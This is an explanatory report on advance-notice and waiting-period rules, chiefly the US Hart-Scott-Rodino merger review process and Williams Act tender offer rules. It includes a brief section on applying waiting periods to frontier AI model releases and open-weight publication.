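# Advance notice and waiting periods before large acquisitions and AI deployments

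## What advance notice and a waiting period are meant to do

A notice-and-wait rule requires a company to report an act to a public authority beforehand and forbids the act until a set time, the waiting period, has passed. The best-known American example is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), which covers large mergers. Companies planning an acquisition above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, then wait, usually 30 days, before closing the deal. Both agencies enforce Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and they decide between themselves which will investigate a given deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) cites an FTC analysis that puts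 reportable deals at around 15 to 20% of American deal activity.

Regulators of medicines and chemicals use versions of the same device, and governments have begun to consider it for powerful AI models.

### Notice alone, notice-and-wait, approval

Suppose Alder, which makes dialysis machines, signs a contract on 1 March to buy Birch, its only close competitor. The two companies want to close the deal on 15 March.

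If the law requires only notice, Alder files a report on 1 March and closes its purchase of Birch on 15 March as planned. The authority's staff have two weeks to read the report, and if they ask for sales figures, Alder has an incentive to answer slowly. They may conclude in June that the merger will raise prices. By then Alder has dismissed Birch's sales force and moved its production, and the authority has to sue to break up the merged company.

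Under a notice-and-wait rule with a 30-day waiting period, companies that file notice of a deal on 1 March cannot legally close it until 31 March. If the authority has not acted by then, the deal can go ahead, which is known as default clearance. An authority that opposes the deal has to act before that date, for instance by asking a court to stop it.

In an approval regime, Alder still may not buy Birch if 31 March passes without a response from the authority. Alder has to persuade the authority to approve the deal. So when the authority is slow or short of people, the two stricter rules fail differently, because a notice-and-wait rule lets harmful deals through and an approval regime holds up harmless ones.

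The United States has tried all of these in merger law. From 1967 the FTC used its investigative powers to demand "special reports" giving 60 days' warning of certain mergers, at first in food distribution and cement. According to the FTC's own history of the HSR Act, the agency extended the programme in 1969 to any corporation under its jurisdiction with at least $250 million in assets or sales that was buying a firm with at least $10 million. The programme did not require companies to delay their mergers. In a speech for the Act's twentieth anniversary, William Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, said that merging companies therefore had no incentive to provide information quickly and could close while FTC staff were still reviewing the deal. In the same period, the FTC ordered some companies whose past mergers it had found unlawful to get its approval before later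 ones.

According to the Cato Institute's *Premerger Notification*, the agencies had also been asking Congress for an automatic stay since the mid-1950s. This would have let them halt a deal until a federal court ruled on its legality, merely by certifying to the court that the public interest required the delay. Under the current HSR Act, they have to ask a court for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that stops the deal while the case goes on), and the judge can refuse.

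### Why act beforehand: the El Paso case

Authorities make merging firms wait mainly because a completed merger is hard to reverse. The buyer sells or replaces the acquired firm's equipment, folds its technology and trademarks into its own, and moves or dismisses its managers. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the HSR Act's sponsors, told the House that separating the two firms afterwards was "like trying to unscramble an omelet". If it were easy, an authority could let the deal happen and step in if prices rose.

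Congress's main example was El Paso Natural Gas's acquisition of Pacific Northwest Pipeline. The U.S. District Court for Colorado recounted the history in *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Company* (1972). In 1954 El Paso was the only out-of-state supplier of natural gas to California. That year Pacific Northwest, a newcomer, got federal permission to build a pipeline from New Mexico to Washington State, and it began trying to sell gas in California too. It never succeeded, but its attempts led to a price cut and other concessions for a large California utility. Pacific Northwest turned down El Paso's first offer in December 1955. The company's directors accepted a share exchange in November 1956, and by May 1957 El Paso held 99.8% of Pacific Northwest's stock.

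The Justice Department sued in July 1957. The next month El Paso asked the Federal Power Commission, the pipeline regulator of the day, for permission to absorb Pacific Northwest's assets. The Commission agreed on 23 December 1959 and El Paso completed the merger eight days later, in a rush, as one government lawyer later told the Senate, for the sake of a $9 million tax advantage. The Supreme Court afterwards held that the Commission should have waited for the antitrust case. (So an approval regime did cover part of this deal. It was in the hands of a regulator that did not wait for the competition question to be settled.)

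In 1964 the Supreme Court found the acquisition unlawful and ordered divestiture, the sale of the acquired business, "without delay". The divestiture took another ten years. The Justice Department and El Paso agreed on terms, but the Court rejected them because they would not restore a competitor in California. A new judge took over in April 1967, heard twenty-two intervening parties and nine would-be buyers, and issued a decree in 1968. The Court rejected that too, because of how it divided the gas reserves and the ties it left between El Paso and the new company. In 1972 the judge dropped his first-choice buyer because another company was taking control of it, and chose the runner-up rather than reopen the hearings. By then gas was short across the country, and he found that suppliers no longer competed to serve new demand in California. The competition that divestiture was meant to restore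 had disappeared for other reasons.

Baer says the case took 17 years in total and repeats an estimate that El Paso made $10 million in profit each year it kept the company. The case went to the Supreme Court six times according to the congressional reports, but eight times according to two government lawyers who worked on it.

El Paso's purchase of Pacific Northwest does not fit well with the "midnight deals" that the FTC's history discusses alongside it, which were mergers that companies closed quickly to escape government intervention. The Justice Department sued about two months after El Paso had finished buying the shares, and *Time*, in *Oil & Gas*, noted that El Paso was then still running the two companies separately. The companies merged their assets 29 months after the suit began. The government knew about the deal in time to seek a court order keeping the companies apart, but no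 such order was in place. John Dougherty, one of the government's lawyers, told the Senate that without the asset merger the case could have ended in 1964 with a sale of Pacific Northwest's stock. A 30-day wait would not have been enough on its own, because a court would still have had to keep the deal on hold through years of litigation. A short wait gives the government time to prepare its request for an injunction.

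### From El Paso to the 1976 Act

El Paso was an extreme case but not an isolated one. Papercraft bought CPS Industries in 1967. In June 1971 the FTC ordered it to sell CPS within six months, but the sale took four more years, partly because Papercraft first asked for seven and a half times what it had paid. The economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 merger cases that the government had filed between 1950 and 1960. By Baer's account of that study, the average time from acquisition to divestiture was five and a half years, and Elzinga judged the relief "unsuccessful" or "deficient" in about 90% of the cases. Of the four good outcomes, three were mergers that the government had stopped before closing. Four cases is a very small sample, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in that era, so losses in court don't explain the poor results.

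Baer also cites a count of 167 merger challenges from 1956 to 1971, in which the government asked for a preliminary injunction only 50 times. He infers that the government found out too late in close to 70% of problem mergers. That figure is probably too high because, as he acknowledges in a footnote, the companies in some of those cases had voluntarily postponed the deal, so the government didn't need an injunction.

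A 1908 bill would in effect have required large firms to submit proposed mergers to the government, which could disapprove them. The bill failed, and the Clayton Act of 1914 did not require notice. President Eisenhower endorsed premerger notice in 1956, and successive FTC chairs pressed for it. Congress passed a notice requirement as one part of a three-part antitrust bill, whose committee reports cited El Paso and Papercraft. President Ford signed the bill on 30 September 1976. The next day the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton (1976) sent his clients a three-sentence memo saying that the notice provisions would take effect in 150 days and that "now is the time to act on any contemplated deals". The implementing rules, however, did not come into force until September 1978.

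### Four conditions for a useful wait

The history suggests what has to be true before a waiting period is worth its cost:

1. The authority learns something, from the notice or during the wait, that it did not know already.
2. It has staff to study what it learns.
3. It has the power to act on what they find.
4. Acting later would cost more, or would be impossible.

The special reports of 1967 failed because the FTC learned about the mergers but had no power to delay them. A company can also file the required notice without giving the authority the information it needs. In 1995, when Automatic Data Processing was buying a competitor in information systems for car salvage yards, it submitted its HSR notification without any of the internal studies of the deal that the form requires. The deal closed, and the FTC discovered the documents only after members of the public complained about the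 merger. The company later paid $2.97 million to settle the matter.

Whether the agencies have enough staff is harder to judge from outside. The congressional committees of 1976 expected 100 to 150 filings a year, but the agencies received 861 in fiscal year 1979 and 3,087 in 1996. Salop and Scott Morton (2021), in *The 2010 HMGs Ten Years Later*, argue that tight resources force the agencies into triage that inevitably leaves harmful mergers unchallenged. A federal court observed in February 2026 that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation or further request, which could mean that most deals are harmless or that the agencies have too few staff to look into all the harmful ones.

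The fourth condition is a matter of degree even for mergers. Default clearance under the HSR Act doesn't prevent the agencies from challenging a completed deal, though they rarely do.

Baer's main example of the Act working is a case in which all four conditions held. In 1995 Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, proposed to buy half of Kern River, its only possible competitor. During the waiting period, FTC staff found evidence that removing this competitor was a main reason for the deal and that the threat of its entry was already lowering prices. The Commission authorised a suit for an injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. The case took months, while one with very similar facts took 17 years. Baer ran the bureau that handled the Questar case, and no court tested the bureau's evidence, but the comparison of timing is fair.

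### What the conditions mean for AI models

A training run is the long computation in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each law defines the term differently. Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government body that tests frontier models.

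These acts differ sharply on the fourth condition. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can later withdraw it, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. If irreversibility is the reason for waiting, the case for a wait is much stronger before open-weight publication than before an ordinary release.

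### Three objections

Business lawyers objected to the HSR rules almost from the start. One of them, Richard Pogue, wrote in 1979 that regulation writers had descended "like a swarm of locusts". He complained that the rules covered too many inconsequential deals and burdened and delayed them all. Critics who share this view say the companies in the 92% did nothing wrong, yet have to pay lawyers and keep financing on hold so that the agencies can look for the rest. Some add that delay gives the agencies bargaining power, because a company in a hurry will accept settlement terms it would otherwise fight. Baer called the charge of forced settlements a red herring but admitted that the agencies have "some leverage".

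Bidders have a different worry, which is that announcing a takeover before completing it gives the target's managers time to build defences and rivals time to outbid them. If this happens often enough, investors will stop looking for badly run companies to buy. A minority of the Senate committee warned in 1976 that the Act would interfere with the capital markets and the efficient allocation of resources. After the Act had been in effect for about a year, Stephen Volk reported that it had "not had a profound effect" on who won struggles for corporate control. This is one lawyer's early impression, and it concerns a law that generally bars the agencies from making filings public.

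The last objection is that authorities may not use the time. FTC commissioners disagreed about this in 2021. The chair, Lina Khan, and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter cited a surge in filings and scant resources, and said that mergers needed more than a "cursory review". Phillips and Wilson (2021) replied in *Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* that their colleagues were using the surge to justify policy changes. Both positions give sceptics of waiting periods some support, but a figure in Baer's otherwise admiring speech gives them more. Before a reform in April 1995, the FTC and the Justice Department took an average of more than 17 of the initial 30 days to decide which of them would review a contested deal. The reform cut that to about ten.

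## The federal merger clock, step by step

The HSR Act's initial waiting period is 30 days, part of which the FTC and the Justice Department used to spend deciding who would review the deal. About 98% of deals have no other waiting period. In the rest, an agency demands more documents before the 30 days are up, and an extended waiting period starts only once the companies have responded. Many of these companies promise to wait even longer.

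### Filing and the initial wait

Section 18a of title 15 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. The buyer and the seller each send a notification to both agencies, and the waiting period begins once both agencies have both notifications. A company that cannot complete the form may send what it has with a statement explaining why, and that also starts the waiting period. According to the FTC's *Getting in Sync with HSR Timing Considerations* (2017), staff "bounce" a deficient filing, such as one whose fee is late, and the waiting period does not start until the company corrects it. Companies can currently use the form that predates February 2025, because a federal court struck down its replacement.

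The day after receipt is day one, and the wait ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on day 30. If day 30 is a Saturday, Sunday or federal holiday, the wait runs to the end of the next business day. The wait is only 15 days for certain sales by bankrupt companies and for cash tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders for cash. In a tender offer, the bidder's filing alone starts the clock, so a target that opposes the bid cannot gain time by leaving its own form unfinished.

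In most deals nothing further happens. The agencies send no letter when the waiting period ends, and the companies can close the next day.

Either side of a deal can ask for early termination, which ends the wait before day 30. The Act lets the agencies release a deal as soon as they have looked at it, but both agencies have to agree. They then publish the grant, so the companies give up some secrecy in return for speed. The share of requests granted has varied widely. In fiscal year 2016 (federal fiscal years end on 30 September), the agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests, or 80%. For filings made in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, they granted eight of 2,983, so almost every harmless deal waited the full 30 days. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest figures, 265 of 911, or 29%.

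Thirty days can be too short to review a deal that raises concerns. The 1995 reform did not end disputes over which agency takes a case. White & Case's *Turf Wars Intensified* (2020) described disputes that had risen to the FTC's chairman and warned clients that such disputes could use up "a few weeks or more" of the initial period. Staff who get the file on day 23 have a week to decide whether to demand more documents. If they let day 30 pass, they lose the power to extend the wait, so they have a reason to send the demand just in case.

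The buyer can relieve that pressure by withdrawing its notification before the waiting period expires and refiling within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period. According to the FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025), the buyer can do this once without paying a second fee, as long as the deal has not changed materially and neither agency has yet demanded more documents. The extra month can be worthwhile for the buyer because such a demand could delay the deal for much longer. The FTC has said that the extra time sometimes lets staff conclude that they do not need more documents, or at least helps them ask for fewer.

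### Second requests and lawsuits

If an agency still has doubts as the initial waiting period runs out, it can issue a second request, which demands further documents and information. This pauses the waiting period until both companies certify that they have substantially complied. The agency then has up to 30 more days, or 10 in a cash tender offer or bankruptcy sale. In a tender offer, the extra days start when the bidder certifies, even if the target has not.

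The agency therefore decides whether to extend the wait, but the companies largely decide when the extended period begins. Under a safeguard Congress added in 2000, a company that finds the demand excessive can petition a senior agency official who is not responsible for reviewing the enforcement recommendation in its case. The agency cannot lengthen the extended period without a court order. If it thinks a company is holding documents back, it can go to a federal district court, which must extend the wait until the company substantially complies.

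A false certification would start the last 30 days of the waiting period before the agency had the evidence. The Antitrust Division alleged that Amedisys, a home health care provider that the insurer UnitedHealth was buying, falsely certified that it had responded completely to the Division's document requests. Under a settlement that a court approved in December 2025, Amedisys has to pay $1.1 million for the false certification.

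When the extended period ends, the deal can close unless a court has blocked it. To seek a court order blocking the deal, the agency files a complaint alleging that the merger would break the antitrust laws, asks for a preliminary injunction, and certifies that it believes the public interest requires one. The district court's chief judge must then immediately notify the chief judge of the regional court of appeals, who assigns a judge to the case.

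The FTC won one of the merger challenges it filed in 2025 and lost another. In August it challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve. The agency said the deal would combine the only two companies with clinical trials under way for a device that treats a potentially fatal heart condition. A judge granted the injunction after a multi-day hearing, and the companies dropped the deal. In March the agency had sued to stop GTCR, which owned the medical coatings maker Biocoat, from buying Biocoat's competitor Surmodics, but the court ruled against the FTC. The agency still counts the suit as a partial success because it led the companies to sell some of Biocoat's coatings business.

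An agency can also let the waiting period expire and keep investigating. Phillips and Wilson complained in 2021 that their own agency, the FTC, was investigating deals after they had closed instead of issuing second requests in time. If they were right, the FTC was giving up the main advantage of a waiting period.

### One deal on the calendar

Suppose Alder and Birch, the dialysis-machine makers from the earlier example, file their notifications on Monday 1 June 2026. The table shows the date the waiting period would end in several scenarios. In the last two rows, Alder makes a cash tender offer for Birch's shares instead of signing a merger agreement.

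| What happens after the filing on 1 June 2026 | The waiting period ends on |
|---|---|
| The agencies do nothing | Wednesday 1 July |
| Alder withdraws by 1 July and refiles on Thursday 2 July | Monday 3 August |
| An agency issues a second request on 1 July, and both companies comply by Monday 2 November | Wednesday 2 December |
| Cash tender offer: the agencies do nothing | Tuesday 16 June |
| Cash tender offer: an agency issues a second request on 16 June, and Alder complies on 2 November | Thursday 12 November |

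In the second row, 30 days from 2 July is Saturday 1 August, so the period ends on Monday 3 August. Alder has to withdraw by 1 July, because after that there is no waiting period left to restart.

The third row shows the case that companies fear. The wait lasts 184 days, but the Act fixes only 60 of them, 30 at the start and 30 at the end. Alder and Birch spend the other 124 days, about four months, collecting and handing over what the agency asked for. The four months is an assumption, and they could be faster or slower. A legislator who wanted to shorten this kind of review would gain much more by limiting what the agency can demand than by cutting the statutory periods.

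Clearance also expires after one year. If the wait ends on 1 July 2026, Alder has until 1 July 2027 to complete the purchase. After that it must file again, with new documents and a new fee, and wait again. If the wait ends on 2 December 2026, the deadline is 2 December 2027. If the companies receive a second request and never certify compliance, their filing lapses 18 months after they made it, on 1 December 2027. The FTC says these limits exist because filings need to reflect current information and intentions.

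### Timing agreements and how long reviews last

Thirty days is little time for the agencies to read two large companies' submissions, decide whether the merger is unlawful and prepare a lawsuit. They therefore ask the companies to sign a timing agreement, a contract in which the companies promise not to close before a certain date or event. The agreement does not extend the statutory waiting period, so a company that closed after that period ended but before the agreement allowed would breach the agreement, not the HSR Act.

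The FTC's Bureau of Competition has published a model agreement under which the companies agree not to close until 60 to 90 days after they have complied with the second request. This range is a benchmark, and complicated cases may exceed it. The companies must also give 30 days' notice before certifying compliance and again before closing. In the example, Alder and Birch would have to notify the FTC by 3 October that they meant to certify on 2 November. Their earliest closing date would then move from 3 December to between 1 and 31 January 2027, depending on the number of days they had agreed to.

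Under the model agreement, the companies also accept a temporary restraining order in advance. If the FTC asks for a preliminary injunction, they may not close the deal until five business days after the court rules. Until then, a company that has signed cannot merge during a government lawsuit the way El Paso did.

Companies in a hurry still agree to give the agency more time, partly because staff who have only 30 days may recommend a lawsuit to be safe, and the companies want time to talk them out of it. The Bureau also warns that companies that try to limit its time may lose the chance to meet senior officials or the commissioners, who will be busy with the recommendation. The agreement is voluntary, but the agency controls much of what the companies would lose by refusing, which is the kind of leverage that Baer conceded in 1996.

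*Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Akin, measures second-request investigations from when companies announce or sign a deal. Those that ended in the first half of 2026 took an average of 9.1 months, with the Justice Department averaging 8.0 and the FTC 10.4. The average was regularly under eight months before 2015 and peaked at 13.1 in the third quarter of 2025. Under the model agreement, Alder and Birch would wait seven or eight months, which is close to the 2026 average, though their wait is counted from filing, which comes later than the announcement or signing.

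These figures are the best public measure available, but they are incomplete. Because the agencies must keep investigations confidential, Akin relies on their announcements and on company disclosures, such as securities filings. It probably misses many investigations that ended without public disclosure. Its count also stops when the agency decides whether to challenge the deal, so it excludes any litigation that follows. The Justice Department sued over UnitedHealth's purchase of Amedisys in November 2024, and a court approved the settlement 13 months later.

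Akin attributes the recent drop to the Trump administration's promise to speed up reviews. That may be right, but Akin advises merging companies and so has some reason to welcome the policy, and other things changed too. Cases left over from the previous administration had pushed up the 2025 average, and settlements, which that administration disliked, came back. The Justice Department now says it uses "targeted" second requests, under which companies hand over priority material first and may never have to produce the rest. It announced this too late to explain much of the drop, and it can still demand everything. Akin questions how much work this will save companies.

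### Few deals need study, or few get it

Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025. The FTC excludes 62 of these from its percentages, mostly because the agencies had no power to issue a second request for them. Of the remaining 1,944, one agency or the other opened an initial investigation into 189 (9.7%). They issued 41 second requests (2.1%).

The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals in the same year. They challenged five in court and settled five. Companies abandoned another four, and they restructured the last four after the Justice Department raised concerns. Two of the 18 had never gone through the HSR process. The other 16 equal about 0.8% of the deals reported that year, but the percentage is approximate because some of the 16 must have been reported in an earlier year.

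So the agencies look into about one deal in ten, study one in fifty closely and act against one in 120. One possible explanation is that most reported deals are harmless. There is decent evidence for this in the annual report's tables. In 437 of the 1,944 deals there was no sales figure for the buyer, usually because it was newly formed, was foreign with no American revenue, or had not yet earned anything from its investments. Many such buyers have no business that could compete with the target. The agencies opened initial investigations into 11 of these deals and issued no second requests. (A new investment vehicle can have relatives that do compete with the target, so the category isn't entirely safe.)

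The competing explanation is that the agencies can closely investigate only a few dozen deals a year, however many are filed. The 2021 surge in filings is the closest thing to a test of this.

| Fiscal year | Deals open to a second request | Second requests by the FTC | Second requests by the Justice Department | Share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,580 | 23 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,413 | 43 | 23 | 1.9% |
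| 2022 | 3,029 | 25 | 22 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,735 | 26 | 11 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 1,973 | 30 | 29 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 1,944 | 20 | 21 | 2.1% |

The number of deals more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, while the number of second requests rose by 38%. In 2022, there were almost twice as many deals as in 2020, but the agencies issued one fewer second request. If the additional deals had been as risky as the usual ones, the number of second requests should have roughly doubled. The table is consistent with either a limit on staff or a surge made up mostly of harmless deals.

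In 2021, Phillips and Wilson pointed out that the Justice Department was handling the same surge within the statutory deadlines while the FTC was missing them, even when timing agreements had given it extra time. They blamed FTC policy, which had widened the range of deals the agency found worrying. But the Justice Department may have kept up partly by taking on less. It issued slightly fewer second requests in 2021 than in 2020, while the FTC's number almost doubled.

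Another clue is how close investigations end. If the agencies had staff to spare, they would probably investigate many doubtful deals and find nothing wrong with most of them. Of the 16 investigations whose outcomes Akin charts for the first half of 2026, seven ended in a settlement, two ended in an abandoned deal, and seven ended with the companies getting through without a remedy. Since more than half ended in a changed or abandoned deal, some deals that narrowly escaped a close investigation would probably have ended the same way. Sixteen is a small number, though, and a company may settle because it is short of time rather than because its merger was harmful.

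The agencies' attention also goes mainly to large deals. They issued second requests in four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and four of the 542 worth less than $300 million. This is a sensible way to ration effort because large deals can do more damage, but a merger of the only two suppliers in a small market could easily be worth less than $300 million. The two agencies' spending on antitrust work fell from $511 million in fiscal year 2024 to $462 million in 2025, though the number of deals barely changed. Merger filing fees brought in $564 million in 2025, more than the agencies spent on antitrust work.

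Both explanations are probably true of different deals. Most of the 1,944 don't seem to have needed more than a few days of review, but the number of close investigations seems to depend on staffing as well as risk. To find out how many harmful mergers the agencies miss, someone would have to sample the deals they let pass and check what happened to prices afterwards. The annual report doesn't include such a check.

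### Jumping the gun

The Act forbids a company to acquire another "directly or indirectly" before the waiting period ends. The agencies apply this to control as well as legal title, so a buyer can commit a violation, known as gun-jumping, by closing early or by taking over the target's decisions. Without this rule, the deadlines would have little effect, because the buyer could run the target's business in the meantime.

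The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 for each day of violation. Agencies normally raise the figure for inflation every January, but the 2025 amount still applies. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2026) told agencies to leave their penalties unchanged because a government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data for the calculation.

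The record settlement for gun-jumping came in January 2025 and involved three crude oil producers. Verdun Oil, which shared its management with XCL Resources, had agreed on 26 July 2021 to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC, XCL and Verdun began running parts of EP's business on the day they signed. They ordered EP to stop drilling and developing planned wells. XCL worked with EP on its customer contracts and deliveries in Utah, and Verdun coordinated with EP on the prices EP charged customers in Texas. The government said that EP then ran short of oil when American oil prices were at their highest in years.

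The government argued in a Federal Register notice on the case that the companies had transferred "beneficial ownership" of EP, which roughly means the substance of owning it without the formal title. On this view, the ban on taking control applies from the moment of signing, including the weeks before the buyer files its notification.

The conduct lasted 94 days, until the companies amended their contract on 27 October 2021 and gave EP back its independence. The merger review continued separately. FTC staff found that the deal would combine two of only four significant producers in the Utah market, and in March 2022 the companies agreed to sell all of EP's business there. The wait ended on 25 March 2022, eight months after signing.

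The penalty was $5.6 million. Gibson Dunn (2025) reports that XCL and Verdun jointly owed half and EP owed the other half, and that the Justice Department had settled another gun-jumping case, against Legends Hospitality, for $3.5 million a few months earlier. The maximum daily penalty when the government sued was $51,744, so 94 days come to about $4.9 million for each company and $14.6 million for all three. They paid 38% of that, or 0.4% of the price of the deal. There was no trial, so no court tested the government's account of the harm. Still, if early control of a $1.4 billion company is worth much to a buyer, a penalty this size is not a strong deterrent. It was also slow, since the court entered final judgment only in February 2026, more than four years after the conduct stopped.

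The agencies generally don't seek a penalty for an honest first failure to file if the company reports it promptly and explains how it happened. They received 31 late "corrective" filings in fiscal year 2025. For repeated or deliberate violations, the daily maximum can add up to a large penalty. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered or withheld documents in some of its HSR filings and had failed to make others. The maximum penalty in that case is over $650 million, more than a hundred times what the oil companies paid. The case was still pending in June 2026.

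## Hostile takeovers and the case for secrecy

When Alder and Birch agree to merge, both companies want the deal to close and lose by waiting. In a hostile takeover, Birch's managers oppose the deal, so Alder makes a tender offer directly to Birch's shareholders. Delay then hurts Alder and helps Birch's managers. For that reason, Congress decided in 1968 that a bidder could keep its offer secret until the day it opened. Many states then tried to require bidders to give earlier notice.

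### Why a bidder wants surprise

Suppose Birch's shares trade at $40, and Alder plans to offer $50 because it thinks it can run the company better. If Alder has to announce the offer 20 days before shareholders can accept it, traders will buy Birch's shares in the meantime, and the price may climb past $50. A rival can read the announcement and offer $52 without having spent months finding out that Birch was badly run.

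Birch's managers can use the time too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, once told the U.S. Supreme Court that a target can use a delay to buy back its own shares, issue new ones, raise its dividend, take out loans with restrictive terms, merge with a friendlier company or sue the bidder. The SEC's list also included buying another company so that the takeover would break the antitrust laws. For example, Birch might buy a firm that competes with Alder in another product, which would give the FTC one more reason to stop the deal.

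Representative Rodino described similar tactics in 1976, when he explained why the HSR Act should not delay cash tender offers for long. He said a target could give its managers costly lifetime employment contracts or quickly reincorporate in a state with an anti-takeover law.

A target's share price often rises before a takeover is announced. In *Mark-up Pricing in M&A*, Schwert describes research on takeovers in which the SEC had successfully prosecuted insider trading. Almost half of the price rise in the month before the first announcement came on days when insiders were trading illegally. Schwert also cites Jarrell and Poulsen, who studied 172 successful cash tender offers from 1981 to 1985 and found only weak evidence that bidders offset an early price rise by adding less on top of it. Bidders therefore tended to pay more in total when the price had already risen. Some of those targets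 may have been worth more, but a bidder who fears leaks would expect this pattern.

*The Economic Effects of Federal and State Regulations of Cash Tender Offers* (Jarrell and Bradley, 1980) turned the bidder's complaint into a general argument. As Schumann (1987) summarises it in *State Regulation of Takeovers and Shareholder Wealth*, finding a badly run company and working out how to improve it costs money, and a bidder that has to disclose its plans and then wait gives its findings to rivals for free. It must then pay more to beat them, so some bidders will stop looking for such companies. Shareholders get a higher price if their company still receives a bid, but nothing if the bid it would otherwise have received is never made.

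### Why shareholders might want the delay

A shareholder who gets a surprise offer of $50 needs to know who is buying, with whose money and for what purpose. Before 1968, someone seeking control through a cash tender offer did not have to file this information, although someone seeking it through a proxy contest, in which rival groups compete for shareholders' votes, did. *During The Tender Offer* quotes Senator Harrison Williams describing this gap to the Senate in 1967.

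Shareholders can also feel forced to sell. If Alder offers $50 for just over half of Birch's shares, and shareholders expect it to buy out the rest later at $38, each of them has a reason to accept the $50 even if they think the company is worth $55 a share. More time gives shareholders a chance to hear from Birch's managers and from other bidders, but it does not remove this pressure.

Lucian Bebchuk, a legal scholar, made the most direct reply to Jarrell and Bradley in a 1982 article that Schumann discusses. He argued that delay creates an auction, and that no takeover should close before others have had a chance to bid, because the first bidder may not be the one that could make the most of the company. He thought the extra cost would not significantly reduce the number of takeovers. Shareholders as a group gain from delay if he was right about that, but may lose if Jarrell and Bradley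 were right, because the higher prices come with fewer bids.

Some people who don't own shares also have an interest in delay. In 1982 Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a small regional company may face a bidder with far more money and takeover experience. He said that when a buyer moves the company's headquarters away, the city loses managers who led its civic life and some of the money that supported its charities.

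### The advance notice that Congress dropped

Senator Williams's bill of October 1965 would have required anyone planning a cash tender offer for more than 5% of a class of a company's shares to notify the company and file a public statement with the SEC at least 20 days before the offer opened. The SEC told Congress that shareholders did not need those 20 days. In 1967 Williams proposed a milder version, which would have required the bidder to file confidentially with the SEC five days before opening the offer. Witnesses said that even this might delay an offer "when time was of the essence", and the Senate committee removed it. A House bill of 1970 would have brought advance notice back, but it never left its subcommittee.

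The confidential version would have avoided much of the harm that bidders fear. The SEC's staff could have read the filing for five days before traders, rivals and the target's managers knew about it, unless someone leaked it. The committee dropped this version on the sensible ground that the SEC could already act against a bidder that misled shareholders. A misleading document is fairly easy to correct while shareholders can still take their shares back, whereas a merger of two gas pipelines is hard to undo.

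The Williams Act, which became law on 29 July 1968, therefore requires disclosure on the day the offer opens. The bidder has to tell the SEC, the target and the shareholders who it is, where its money comes from, how many shares it already holds and whether it plans to break up the company. Under the original Act, shareholders who accepted could change their minds during the first seven days, and again after 60 days if the bidder had still not bought their shares. If shareholders offered more shares than the bidder wanted, it had to buy the same proportion of the shares offered by each person who had accepted in the first ten days, so none of them gained by accepting sooner. A bidder that raised its price had to pay the higher price to everyone.

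The SEC has since lengthened these periods. An offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days, and shareholders can withdraw their shares throughout. The bidder's wait starts when it announces the offer, and it does not need government approval. Williams said Congress had taken "extreme care to avoid tipping the scales" towards either managers or bidders.

Some critics think that even this favours managers. The Cato Institute's *1980s takeover boom government regulation* suggests that free-market conservatives and the SEC's economists, who disagreed about much else in the 1980s, might have agreed that repealing the Act was the ideal policy.

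### The shorter period of 2026

Offers must still generally stay open for at least 20 business days, but on 16 April the staff of the SEC (2026) allowed certain offers to close after 10. An outside bidder for a public company qualifies only if the target has already signed a merger agreement and the bidder is offering a fixed cash price for all the shares. The target must publish its response to shareholders by 5:30 p.m. on the next business day. If a second bidder announces an offer, the first offer must stay open for at least 20 business days from its start. The staff can withdraw or change this permission without a full rule change.

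National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Exemptive Order for Equity Tender Offers* (2026) notes that the order does not apply to hostile or competing bids. A hostile bidder must therefore still keep its offer open for four weeks. For friendly bidders, the order's shorter period roughly matches the 15-day HSR wait for cash offers. If Alder had filed its HSR notice and opened a friendly cash offer on Monday 1 June 2026, the offer could have ended on 12 June and the HSR wait on 16 June. Under the old minimum, shareholders would have had until 29 June to respond.

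The SEC's staff attributed the change to faster technology and the risk that markets will move while an offer is open. Companies also have reason to like a shorter period because it gives rival bidders less time. *Tender Offer Period Cut To 10 Business Days* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's note, warns that any regulatory delay, such as a second request, will "increase interloper risk", the risk that another bidder appears. But another bidder would benefit Birch's shareholders. When managers have already agreed to a deal, one of the main reasons to keep the offer open is to let someone offer more. The return to 20 days protects shareholders only if the second bidder can prepare its offer within two weeks.

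### Illinois and *Edgar v. MITE*

When Congress passed the Williams Act, Virginia was the only state with a takeover law. By 1981, 37 states had one. Illinois's law required the advance notice that Congress had rejected, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982).

The Illinois law required a bidder to notify the target and the Illinois Secretary of State 20 days before its offer took effect. (One passage of the Court's opinion gives the period as 20 business days.) During that time the bidder could not tell shareholders about its offer, but the target's managers could discuss it with them freely.

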